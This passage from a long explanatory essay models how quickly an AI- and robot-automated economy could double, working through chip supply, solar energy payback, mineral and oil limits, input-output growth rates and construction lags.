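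Ordering early also works only if suppliers can fill the orders. ASML could not deliver 300 EUV machines next year at any realistic price, however small their share of the world's capital. Binder's argument is therefore strongest once an economy has been growing fast for some time and has expanded its mirror makers, memory plants and fabs in proportion, while his critics have the better case for the years before that.

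### Could older chips run the robots?

One of Binder's readers asked whether the shortage would apply only to leading-edge chips. The reader suggested that EUV machines might be hard to scale up, while manufacturers could expand older kinds of production much more easily.

Nvidia's A100 processor from 2020, which TSMC made without EUV, gives an idea of how much performance chips lose without it. Eight A100s deliver about 5 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, roughly a third of the 16 PFLOP/s from the eight H100s in Binder's server. Neither figure includes the speedup from skipping zeros. The A100s also use nearly twice as much electricity per calculation. Some of the difference comes from the H100's better design rather than its finer circuits. Having a third of the computing power would be a real disadvantage, but it would not prevent automation unless AI needed much more computation than the central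 estimate.

Small chips for motors, sensors and power supplies don't need EUV. Defects also ruin a smaller share of them. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 78% of half-square-centimetre chips would work, compared with 2% of large AI processors. A robot could use these small chips for quick reactions and larger processors in a data centre for planning.

Falling back on older chips would not remove every shortage. ASML sold about 250 new non-EUV lithography machines in 2025, but supplies of the most capable ones are also limited, according to StatementDog. AI processors of either generation need high-bandwidth memory. Older fabs also tend to have more manual work. Tom's Hardware reports that STMicroelectronics, a European company, plans to put more than 100 humanoid robots into its older fabs over the next few years for jobs such as loading wafers, which ceiling hoists do in newer fabs.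 The company has shown one robot loading a box of wafers into a machine.

### When chips help to make more chips

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the chip-production feedback loop begins when AI and robots do all the work of building and running fabs, including mining the raw materials. More fabs make more chips, the chips are used to train and run better AI, and the AI designs better robots to build more fabs. AI could start two faster loops earlier, first by improving its own software and then by improving chip designs.

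Davidson and colleagues expect chip production to be automated last because it combines many kinds of physical and cognitive work. They also expect this feedback loop to have the longest delays because fabs take years to build. But they think it is the most likely of the three loops to speed up AI progress by itself. They put the chance at about 80%, ignoring regulation and conflict, and describe their numbers as very rough.

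They reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs. This alone would give steady exponential growth, with each doubling taking as long as the last. If the robots also improved their own technology, as Davidson and colleagues think likely, each doubling would take less time than the last. Scarce materials could slow growth, though they argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

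Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could increase computing power about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. That is about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year. They note that Nvidia's AI chip revenue had doubled roughly every 12 months in recent years. If revenue is a fair guide, the supply of AI chips has already grown about this fast without automated fabs. But revenue also reflects prices, and chipmakers could meet part of the demand by making AI processors with capacity that would otherwise have gone to phone or computer chips. They cannot keep doing that once AI takes most of the capacity.

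Further growth would then depend on the whole chain of suppliers. Davidson and colleagues distinguish automating the final construction of a fab, which has a fairly short delay, from automating "the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines". They expect AI progress from the faster loops to shorten these delays. If robots cut construction from four years to six months but Zeiss still needed two years to expand its mirror production, the new fabs would lack EUV machines.

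## Energy and minerals for a growing automated economy

Fabs, robots and data centres all need electricity, so an automated economy would have to expand its power supply about as fast as its factories. Building power plants also takes energy. For a solar panel, this includes the energy to smelt metal, melt glass and purify silicon. A power source's energy payback time is how long it must run to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

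Suppose a solar farm has a payback time of *T* years. Its yearly output is then enough to build 1/*T* new farms. Even if the owner used all the electricity for this, the number of farms could grow no faster than

*growth rate* = 1 / *T*,

which makes the shortest possible doubling time 0.69 × *T*. With a payback time of one year, solar power could double every 8.3 months at best, and nothing would be left over for other uses. At slower growth, the share of output that goes into expansion is

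*share* = growth rate × *T*.

Doubling once a year with a one-year payback would take 69% of the electricity, leaving 31% for all the factories, robots and computers.

### Payback times today

Solar power systems take about one year, depending on location, to generate as much energy as was used to make them, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a regular survey from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. The previous year's edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025) gives an energy payback time of 1.1 years for European-made systems in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south. It attributes much of the past improvement to thinner wafers and more efficient cells, which cut the silicon needed per watt from 16 grams in 2004 to about 2 grams in 2024.

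Location can make a larger difference than this. Fraunhofer's researchers calculated that the same Chinese-made rooftop system would pay back its energy in 0.44 years in India but 1.42 years in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). India is sunnier than Canada, but not three times as sunny, so much of the gap probably comes from the accounting. Such studies usually credit a panel with the fuel that local power stations would have burned to make the same electricity. An inefficient coal plant burns about three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity, so a panel that replaces coal power appears to pay back its energy sooner.

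An economy without fuel-burning plants would get no such credit. In the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder counts only the electricity delivered and uses US input-output tables to estimate a payback time of 1.6 years for large solar farms. That would limit doubling to about once every 13 months.

Wind turbines usually take six months to a year to generate as much energy as went into them. Estimates of this time for nuclear power vary much more, partly because older enrichment plants used about 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges to do the same work. Reactors also take many years to build. In an economy that doubles every year, energy that goes into a reactor five years before it starts up could instead have gone into capacity that would have grown 32-fold by then. For this reason, Binder considers nuclear fission a poor choice for sustained rapid growth.

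Energy payback does not limit solar power today. Global installed capacity grew by about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024, according to Philipps and Warmuth, a doubling time of just under three years. With a one-year energy payback, growth at that rate uses only about 24% of the panels' output.

### A solar panel designed to last one year

Binder thinks the energy payback time of solar panels could fall from a year to about ten days. The saving would come mainly from using far less material. Most of a normal panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades, but a fleet that doubles every few months doesn't need panels that last so long. Better chemistry would contribute little, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy.

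His panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll across the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Two thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Iron-air batteries supply power at night, and aluminium lines carry the electricity to factories.

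| Design | Energy payback, days | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays, days |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the user, no storage | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| Beside the user, with storage | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 | 23 |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 | 16 |

Storage shortens the payback at long distances because it evens out the flow of power. Without batteries, the line has to carry the whole midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

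The last column includes the energy it takes to build the factories that make the equipment. In a slow-growing economy, a factory's energy cost is spread over decades of output. In a fast-growing one most factories are new, so each has to recover that cost quickly. For the design in the bottom row, Binder's estimates give

*payback time in days* = 10.4 + 154 × *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate per day. Since *g* can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, the two conditions together give a rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the design would double in 32 days, even before those delays.

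These numbers are engineering estimates for a system that nobody has built. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but manufacturers do not yet mass-produce them. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours and would have to last a year. Binder also relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help design the system and estimate the factories' size and construction time. He warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy needed to build the system is spread over many components.

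Binder estimates that if energy were free but factories stayed as they are, growth would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which would shorten the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. The economy would still take far longer than two weeks to double, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. Robot and chip production might be even harder to speed up because the supply chains are so long. He expects an economy that ran on today's solar panels to double in about 17 months, so it would gain more from free energy.

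Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, lists cheap, disposable infrastructure as desirable for a fast-growing economy. But short-lived equipment would require a lot of recycling. In Binder's design, matching today's world power use of 18 terawatts would take about 16 million tonnes of copper. If the equipment wore out every year and nobody recycled it, replacing it would use more than two-thirds of the copper the world now mines each year.

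Caesium and iodine would run short sooner, since the design would use up today's known reserves of both before it reached 100 terawatts. Reserves are the part of a resource that companies can profitably extract now, so they grow when prices rise. Seawater could supply more iodine at a higher cost, and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

### Mining poorer ore

Growth forecasts often leave out limits on materials. Davidson and Hadshar, for example, ignore resource constraints "for simplicity" when they describe robots multiplying at a constant rate. The first part of *The AI industrial explosion* estimates the effects of those constraints metal by metal.

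Companies tend to mine the richest deposits first. As the ore grade, or share of metal in the rock, falls, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Halving the grade roughly doubles the equipment and energy needed for this work. Smelting needs hardly change, because mines first concentrate the ore to a standard grade. Across the whole supply chain, a study of 34 metals that Binder cites implies that halving the ore grade raises energy use by only about 50%.

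Among common metals, this matters most for copper. Its average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would take about another 800 million tonnes.

| Size of the economy | Copper ore grade | Rock per tonne of copper, tonnes | Mining equipment per tonne of copper, relative to today |
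|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 | 3.3 |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic. An economy ten times as large that used copper in the same way would need another 7.2 billion tonnes, but geologists put the total resource, including undiscovered deposits, at 5–6 billion. Binder himself expects the trend to break down around this point. A tenfold expansion would therefore depend on using less copper in each machine.

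Iron matters far more to a growing industrial economy than nickel or dysprosium, and its production would be much easier to expand. At ten times today's output, iron mining would need only about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne, compared with four times for nickel and seven times for dysprosium, which keeps the strong magnets in motors working at high temperatures. Dysprosium needs so much more equipment because it occurs mixed with other rare-earth elements. Getting enough of it could mean mining 50 to 100 times its mass in elements that nobody needs.

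Rising mining costs barely slow growth in Binder's model. He calculates that a fully automated economy could grow at 0.79 a year before any deductions. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much equipment, the rate would fall to 0.78. His realistic estimates for all minerals together lower the rate by only about 0.02 because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital.

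That result covers the cost of poorer ore but not the time it takes to open a mine. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that new mines took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Exploration, financing and permits take up much of that time, and robots would shorten only some of it. An economy that doubled every year would probably have to start with deposits companies had already found.

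### Substitutes and the mineralogical barrier

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much. By Binder's figures, making a kilogram of aluminium takes about twice as much energy as making a kilogram of copper, so the two wires take about the same energy to make. As copper ore gets poorer, copper will take more energy to produce, which will give aluminium the advantage.

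Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. Binder says they are also heavier, but a reader replied that they are typically lighter. The extra size would matter more for a motor in a robot's wrist than for a transformer in a substation.

Substitution becomes much more important near what the geologist Brian Skinner called the mineralogical barrier. In richer ore, copper forms its own mineral grains, which a plant can separate by crushing the rock and floating them off in froth. Below a grade of roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock, and a plant would have to break down the rock chemically to free them. This would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Nickel, tin, silver and gold have similar barriers, but iron and aluminium have none.

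The reader who commented on aluminium motors also asked whether Binder had looked at gold and silver, having calculated that extracting today's yearly production of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. This is plausible, because ordinary rock contains only about four parts per billion of gold. Producing 3,600 tonnes a year would mean processing roughly 900 billion tonnes of rock. At $100 a tonne, this would cost $90 trillion for gold alone, not far below the world's annual output.

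The reader also pointed out that people would use less gold as its price rose. Electronics take less than a tenth of the gold sold each year, and most of the rest goes into jewellery, bars and coins. Making ten times as many electronics would still take less gold than mines produce now, and owners hold more than 200,000 tonnes that they could sell. Silver is a bigger concern because industry uses more than half the yearly supply, including a lot for solar panels. Copper can replace it in solar cells, and Binder's plastic panel contains no silver.

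The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the broader objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. Binder's figures for copper and oil support this for present materials. But aluminium, iron and sunlight could support a much larger economy than copper and oil could, so the figures don't imply that output must stop growing. It is harder to estimate how quickly engineers could redesign thousands of products to use these resources.

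### Why oil runs out first

Oil is a tighter limit than any metal because burning it destroys it. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that a third of the oil burned so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making today's machines, roads and buildings.

Expanding that stock fourfold in the same way would take another 1,500 billion barrels, all the remaining oil. But vehicles, aircraft and chemical plants would also burn oil during the expansion. When Binder includes these uses, each addition the size of today's capital stock takes 700–1,000 billion barrels, and the oil would run out when the capital stock reached about 2.5 to 3 times its present size. In his appendix, he puts the practical limit lower, at about double the present size.

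The reader who asked about gold and silver also objected that companies already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's production methods. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large. Coal could support a far larger one, but he expects burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

An all-electric economy avoids the problem but grows more slowly. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. Total electricity demand then rises by only 42%. However, solar and wind plants need more equipment per unit of output, and the economy has to build all of it before receiving the energy.

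| Power source for the whole economy | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels with five times the oil and gas equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Wind, 2023 costs | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear, 2023 costs | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |

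With recent technology, a solar-powered economy would double in nearly two years rather than one. Without batteries it would grow faster, at a rate of 0.61, but factories would lose power every night. Even the four-hour batteries are too small, as the same reader pointed out and Binder agreed. Larger ones would slow growth further unless they became much cheaper.

Philipps and Warmuth report that the price of solar modules drops by about 27% each time cumulative production doubles, and that solar and wind plants are now the cheapest sources of electricity, even with batteries. Lower prices usually mean a product takes less labour, material and equipment to make, though Binder's model already replaces the labour. An economy that doubled its solar production several times would probably use better panels than those in the table.

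### Robots on solar farms

People still do most of the work of building power plants. On a solar farm, crews level the ground, drive steel posts, bolt on frames, lift panels into place, connect the cables and test the system. The work is repetitive, but mud, wind and uneven ground make it harder to automate than factory work.

Lifting solar panels into place is one of the easier steps to automate. AES, an American power company, introduced a robot called Maximo in 2024 and claims it installs panels in half the usual time and at half the cost. In 2025 the Chinese company Leapting said its robot had placed almost 10,000 panels at the Culcairn solar farm in Australia. At about 600 watts a panel, that is about 6 megawatts of a 350-megawatt farm, or less than 2%. Crews still have to wire the panels and connect the farm to the grid.

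Power lines require even more varied work. In Binder's design, a line that carries one gigawatt over 1,000 kilometres needs about 13,000 tonnes of steel towers. He uses an industry figure of 24 hours of labour to put up each tonne, for a total of 312,000 hours, or a year's work for about 156 people. If robots worked as fast as people, 36 of them running nonstop could do it in a year. At the 35% of human speed typical of UBTECH's Walker S2, it would take about 100. Those are small numbers, but the robots would have to climb, lift and bolt outdoors, which is much harder than moving boxes around a factory.

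Data centres like the one in Abilene also need thousands of tradespeople. Most construction robots on the market do a single job, such as printing layouts on floors, drilling holes in ceilings or tying steel reinforcing bars. People still have to pull cables and fit pipes in cramped spaces.

### Waiting for equipment and a grid connection

New power supplies can take longer to arrive than data centres take to build, and much of the delay comes from waiting for equipment. In mid-2025 the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, although Hitachi Energy can make one in a few weeks. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of three main makers of large gas turbines, had sold nearly all its output through 2028. Robots that could wind coils or cast turbine blades would shorten these waits, because the manufacturers are short of production capacity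 and skilled workers.

Projects then have to wait for a grid connection. Before approving a new power plant, grid operators study whether it could overload nearby lines, and the developer may have to pay for upgrades. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants completed in 2023 typically took about five years to go from connection request to operation, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. At the end of 2024, about 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting, nearly twice the capacity of all the power plants then running in the country. Most of these projects will never go ahead, because developers often file several requests and drop the weaker ones.

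AI could help with the studies, which are mostly desk work, and robots could help build the upgrades. Neither would settle who should pay for a new line or whose land it should cross. When Texas paused data-centre connections in August 2026, hiring more electricians would not have shortened the wait. Utilities also have reason to be cautious, because data centres are forecast to cause anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of US electricity growth. If a utility builds for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay.

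Some data-centre developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, though they still have to wait for the turbines. An automated factory could do the same with solar panels and batteries if it had enough land. In Binder's plastic-film design, moving the panels from 1,000 kilometres away to the factory's own site would cut the energy payback time from 10.4 days to 4.3.

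## Calculating how fast an automated economy could double

Energy payback time limits how fast solar farms can multiply. A similar calculation for a whole economy compares the value of its existing machines and buildings with the value of the new ones they could make in a year. Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates this way, assuming that physical technology stays as it is now but that plentiful AI can operate robots and other machines as well as people move their own bodies.

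### Two rough estimates

US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, meaning factories, machines and other equipment. (Davidson and Hadshar print "bn" for both figures, and their summary table has the fraction upside down, but the calculation in their text is sound.) Value added is what a factory's output sells for, minus the materials and services it buys. If all of it took the form of new factories and machines, then producing as much capital as the manufacturers started with would take

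5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This division treats the new factories as idle until the doubling is complete. If each one started work immediately, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and double in 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital also wore out each year, the rate would drop to 0.40 and doubling would take 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust the two-year estimate for other factors. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which they consider a small problem because very ambitious builders have done it faster. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods, and robots would cost something too, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the robots' cost. They also guess that extremely capable AI managers could get enough extra output from the same machines to shorten the doubling time by a factor of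 two to four. This guess accounts for most of the difference between two years and their answer, "roughly 1 year or less".

A second estimate is based on how long a robot would take to earn its own price. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, might get twice as much done per hour as the average worker, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If a robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

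Five months is too short for a doubling time, because the price of a robot covers only a sliver of the factory that made it. A company that spreads the cost of a plant over ten years charges a tenth of it to each year's robots. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the plants have to double too, and that charge becomes ten times as large. With a two-year doubling it becomes five times as large. Let *s* be the share of a robot's price that pays for plant and machinery, and *T* the doubling time in years. The robot's earnings in thousands of dollars then have to cover

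240*T* = 100(1 − *s*) + 100*s* × 10 / *T*.

*T* is 1.2 years if plant and machinery account for a quarter of the price, 1.6 years if they account for half, and 2.0 years if they account for all of it. This matches the one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach by looser reasoning. They also point out that doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all. They then assume that half the cost of a robot today is human desk work, which AI would do for almost nothing, and this returns their estimate to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the manufacturing figures.

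Both estimates leave out most of the supply chain. American manufacturers make machine tools, but they also make medicines, furniture and breakfast cereal, which can't be used to build more machine tools. They also buy electricity, ore and transport, and the $5.4 trillion doesn't include the power stations, mines and railways that provide them. A better calculation has to follow purchases from one industry to the next.

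### Input-output tables

Governments already collect the data for this calculation. An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. The aluminium row, for example, shows how much aluminium aircraft makers buy, and the column for aluminium smelting shows how much electricity and ore smelters use. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis takes years more to assemble the tables, so the latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

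For *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder took 398 industries from these tables and removed households and foreign trade. Everything the economy makes then has one of three uses. Other industries use it up as an input, or it replaces capital that has worn out, or it becomes new capital. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

which rearranges to

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*.

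- *x* is the list of each industry's yearly output.
- *A* is the matrix of inputs. One of its entries is the amount of steel that carmakers use up per unit of cars.
- *D* is the matrix of depreciation, which gives the replacements each industry needs every year per unit of its output. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%.
- *B* is the matrix of capital, the stock of presses, buildings, trucks and so on that an industry must own to produce one unit a year.
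- *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged.

The left side is the amount of each good that remains after supplying inputs and repairs. The right side is the new capital every industry needs to grow at rate *g*. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to find the largest *g* an economy can sustain by reinvesting everything it makes. Economists call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate.

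### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.1 units of machines and 0.3 units of energy. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.1 units of both. Both industries also need 0.1 units of machines per unit of output to replace worn-out ones. Machine makers must own 1.0 units of machines for each unit they produce a year, and energy producers must own 1.5.

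Energy is never capital here, so the industries simply use it up. If *m* is machine output and *e* is energy output, then

*e* = 0.3*m* + 0.1*e*, so *e* = *m* / 3.

The balance for machines is

*m* = 0.1*m* + 0.1*e* + 0.1*m* + 0.1*e* + *g*(1.0*m* + 1.5*e*).

Putting in *e* = *m* / 3 leaves 0.733 = 1.5*g*, so *g* = 0.49 and the economy doubles every 1.4 years. With a yearly output of 300 machines and 100 units of energy, the accounts look like this:

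| Use | Machines | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs for machine makers | 30 | 90 |
| Inputs for energy producers | 10 | 10 |
| Replacing worn-out machines | 40 | – |
| New machines | 220 | – |
| Total output | 300 | 100 |

The two industries together own 450 machines, and 220 / 450 is 0.49.

No other mix of the two industries grows as fast. If energy producers made 150 units while machine makers made 300 machines, 45 units of energy would go unused. The economy would own 525 machines and add only 210 a year, a growth rate of 0.40. If energy producers made only 75 units, machine makers would not have enough energy to run all their equipment.

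With 398 industries the equation can have hundreds of solutions, and a theorem about matrices identifies the one that makes physical sense. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of (*I* − *A* − *D*) gives

(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Bx* = *x* / *g*.

The inverse adds up the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on. As long as the economy produces more than it uses up, the combined matrix on the left has no negative entries. If each industry also depends on all the others, at least indirectly, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that only one growth rate is compatible with a mix in which every industry has positive output. In every other solution, some industry would have to run backwards, for example by turning steel into ore. The mix excludes consumer goods that no producer needs.

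### Binder's results

*The AI industrial explosion* uses American data to calculate a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or one doubling every 1.1 years, if labour is free and plants run as they do today. The table shows how the rate changes with each deduction and with how intensively the plants run.

| Growth rate per year | Current operation | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
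| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| After paying for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| After doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| After construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| After household consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The columns differ in utilization, which is a plant's actual output as a share of what its equipment could produce. At full production, plants use all their machines during their existing shifts. Emergency operation means running day and night, as in a war, with breaks for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column allows no breaks. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The factory data come from a Census Bureau survey in which plants estimate how much they could produce, so the emergency column is based on managers' judgement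 rather than observed output.

Utilization matters this much because a plant that runs longer needs less capital per unit of output. In the two-industry economy, doubling the hours would halve the machines needed and raise growth from 0.49 to 1.07. This assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however many hours they run. If wear also doubled, growth would be 0.98. For the real tables, Binder finds that wear in proportion to use would lower the emergency rate by about 0.025 and the theoretical maximum by about 0.09.

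Today's economy grows much more slowly because companies have little reason to build factories they could not staff. Binder explains that people consume about four-fifths of US output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. On the fastest growth path in his model, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Shifting today's economy to that mix would take years, during which growth would be slower than in the table.

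Paying for robots and data centres lowers growth so little on this path because robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Those shares depend on assumed prices. In the central case, a $30,000 robot does the work of about four people who each earn $70,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of yearly manual wages takes about 10 cents' worth of robot. Data centres add about 5 cents. An industry that spends 30% of its revenue on wages would therefore need only 4.5 cents of extra capital per dollar of output.

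*The AI industrial explosion* also has a pessimistic case in which robots cost ten times as much and need ten times as much computation, so the same industry needs 45 cents of extra capital per dollar of output. The annual growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 at current utilization and from 0.79 to 0.46 in emergency operation. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly, but his table shows the doubling time rising from 1.2 years to 2.1 at current utilization and from 0.88 to 1.5 in emergency operation. If mining costs and lags then reduced growth by about the same proportion as in the central case, doubling would take about two years even with plants working day and night. That is still explosive by historical standards, but the forecast depends heavily on an assumption nobody can yet check. UBTECH says its Walker S2 works at about 35% of human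 speed, and a robot that slow would by itself nearly triple the robot cost per worker replaced.

The bottom row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much a society would choose to consume now rather than invest. If the economy instead reinvested half its output, Binder estimates that both output and consumption would double every 20 months.

To find out whether American data are unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The average was 0.54 a year, excluding Ireland, where multinationals book profits on goods made elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital statistics look faulty. Germany was slowest at 0.39, a doubling every 1.8 years, and France was fastest at 0.68, a doubling about every year. These figures assume current utilization and no deductions. They make it unlikely that the result is peculiar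 to American industry, but they can't rule out an error in the method, which was the same for every country. The calculation leaves out China, which makes more goods than any country on the list but isn't an OECD member.

The agreement between Binder and Forethought's researchers is also weaker confirmation than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting that they compare manufacturing output with capital, and both calculations use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

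### Waiting for factories to open

A real factory uses steel and labour for months before it produces anything, but the balance equation assumes that a machine is useful as soon as it is built. The third part of *The AI industrial explosion* uses a one-industry economy to explain how much this delay slows growth.

Let *K* be the stock of capital and let each unit produce *a* units of new capital a year. Without a delay, the stock grows at rate *a*. With a construction lag of *L* years, the capital that starts work today is what the economy made *L* years ago, when it was smaller:

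d*K*/d*t* = *aK*(*t* − *L*).

If the stock grows steadily, *K*(*t*) is proportional to e^(*gt*). Substituting this gives *g*e^(*gt*) = *a*e^(*g*(*t* − *L*)), and dividing by e^(*gt*) leaves

*g* = *a*e^(−*gL*).

The growth rate is on both sides, so one has to solve for it by repeated guessing. Take *a* = 0.8 and a lag of half a year. A first guess of 0.8 on the right gives 0.54. Putting 0.54 back in gives 0.61, and further rounds settle at 0.59. The half-year lag therefore lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 14. (The 0.59 in the emergency column of Binder's results is a coincidence, since it also includes mining costs.)

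| Lag, years | Growth rate if *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time, years | Growth rate if *a* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 0.37 |

An economy whose factories take four years to open can double in 2.6 years, because builders start new factories long before the earlier ones are finished. But with long lags, better machines speed up growth much less. Doubling productivity, *a*, doubles growth when there is no lag, but raises it by about 65% with a lag of half a year and by only 36% with a lag of four years. Rearranging the formula as *g* = ln(*a* / *g*) / *L* shows why: productivity is inside the logarithm, while the lag divides the whole expression.

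The lag in the formula is shorter than the construction time because builders commit materials gradually. In a factory that takes six months to build, the average beam or machine waits about three months before it is used. Binder's main results assume average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A six-month wait corresponds to about a year of construction, at the fast end of the usual one to two years for a factory. With average waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, his emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 before any mining costs, which means the economy doubles about every year and a half.

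When Binder later gave each industry its own lag, the rate came to 0.68, slightly above the 0.63 to 0.66 he gets from two uniform lags. For this version, *The AI industrial explosion* assumes that AGI eliminates all regulatory delay and that robot crews match the fastest construction demonstrated so far. The remaining lags include the time needed for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure.

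He also leaves out order backlogs, such as the long wait for transformers, arguing that time spent in a queue is not production time. This is right for an economy that has been growing steadily and has enough transformer plants, but much too optimistic for the first years of a boom, when all the buyers order at once.

### What the tables could hide

The American data describe production methods from 2017. Engineers chose those methods for factories staffed by people earning human wages, so a robot economy could probably grow faster with different ones. Some changes since then would slow growth instead, such as replacing oil and gas with solar power and batteries. The 2017 tables also contain no industry that makes general-purpose robots, so Binder modeled one as 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. He assumed that its factories need as much capital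 as car plants. These are reasonable guesses, but precision reducers and dexterous hands may be harder to make than the average car part.

Another objection is that the tables are in dollars, while steel and electricity have to balance in tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Binder replies that the tables are detailed enough to track the physical quantities closely. Price changes alone don't affect the calculated growth rate, because a price only sets how much of a good counts as one unit. If the price of energy tripled in the two-industry economy, each dollar of machines would use 90 cents of energy instead of 30, but each dollar of energy would need only a third as many machines, so the growth rate would still be 0.49.

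The calculation becomes less accurate when one industry sells several different goods, or charges its customers different prices for the same one. It assumes, for example, that a dollar of "machinery" takes the same mix of inputs whether it buys part of a forklift or part of a chip-making tool. Leaving out foreign trade makes this worse, because the model in effect replaces a Dutch lithography machine or a Japanese gearbox with the average product of the corresponding American industry.

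The capital data are even coarser. The government publishes them for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assigns each detailed industry the capital per dollar of output of the broad industry it belongs to. This averaging can change the answer. The OECD data, with only 45 industries, give 0.54 for the United States, while the 398-industry tables give 0.61. Binder attributes the gap to the lost detail, but the two calculations also use different capital statistics, so the gap does not isolate the effect of detail.

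A single scarce machine could disappear into these averages. The lag formula gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose a share *s* of all capital consists of a component that takes *L* years to make, and everything else is available at once. Then

*g*(1 − *s* + *s*e^(*gL*)) = *a*.

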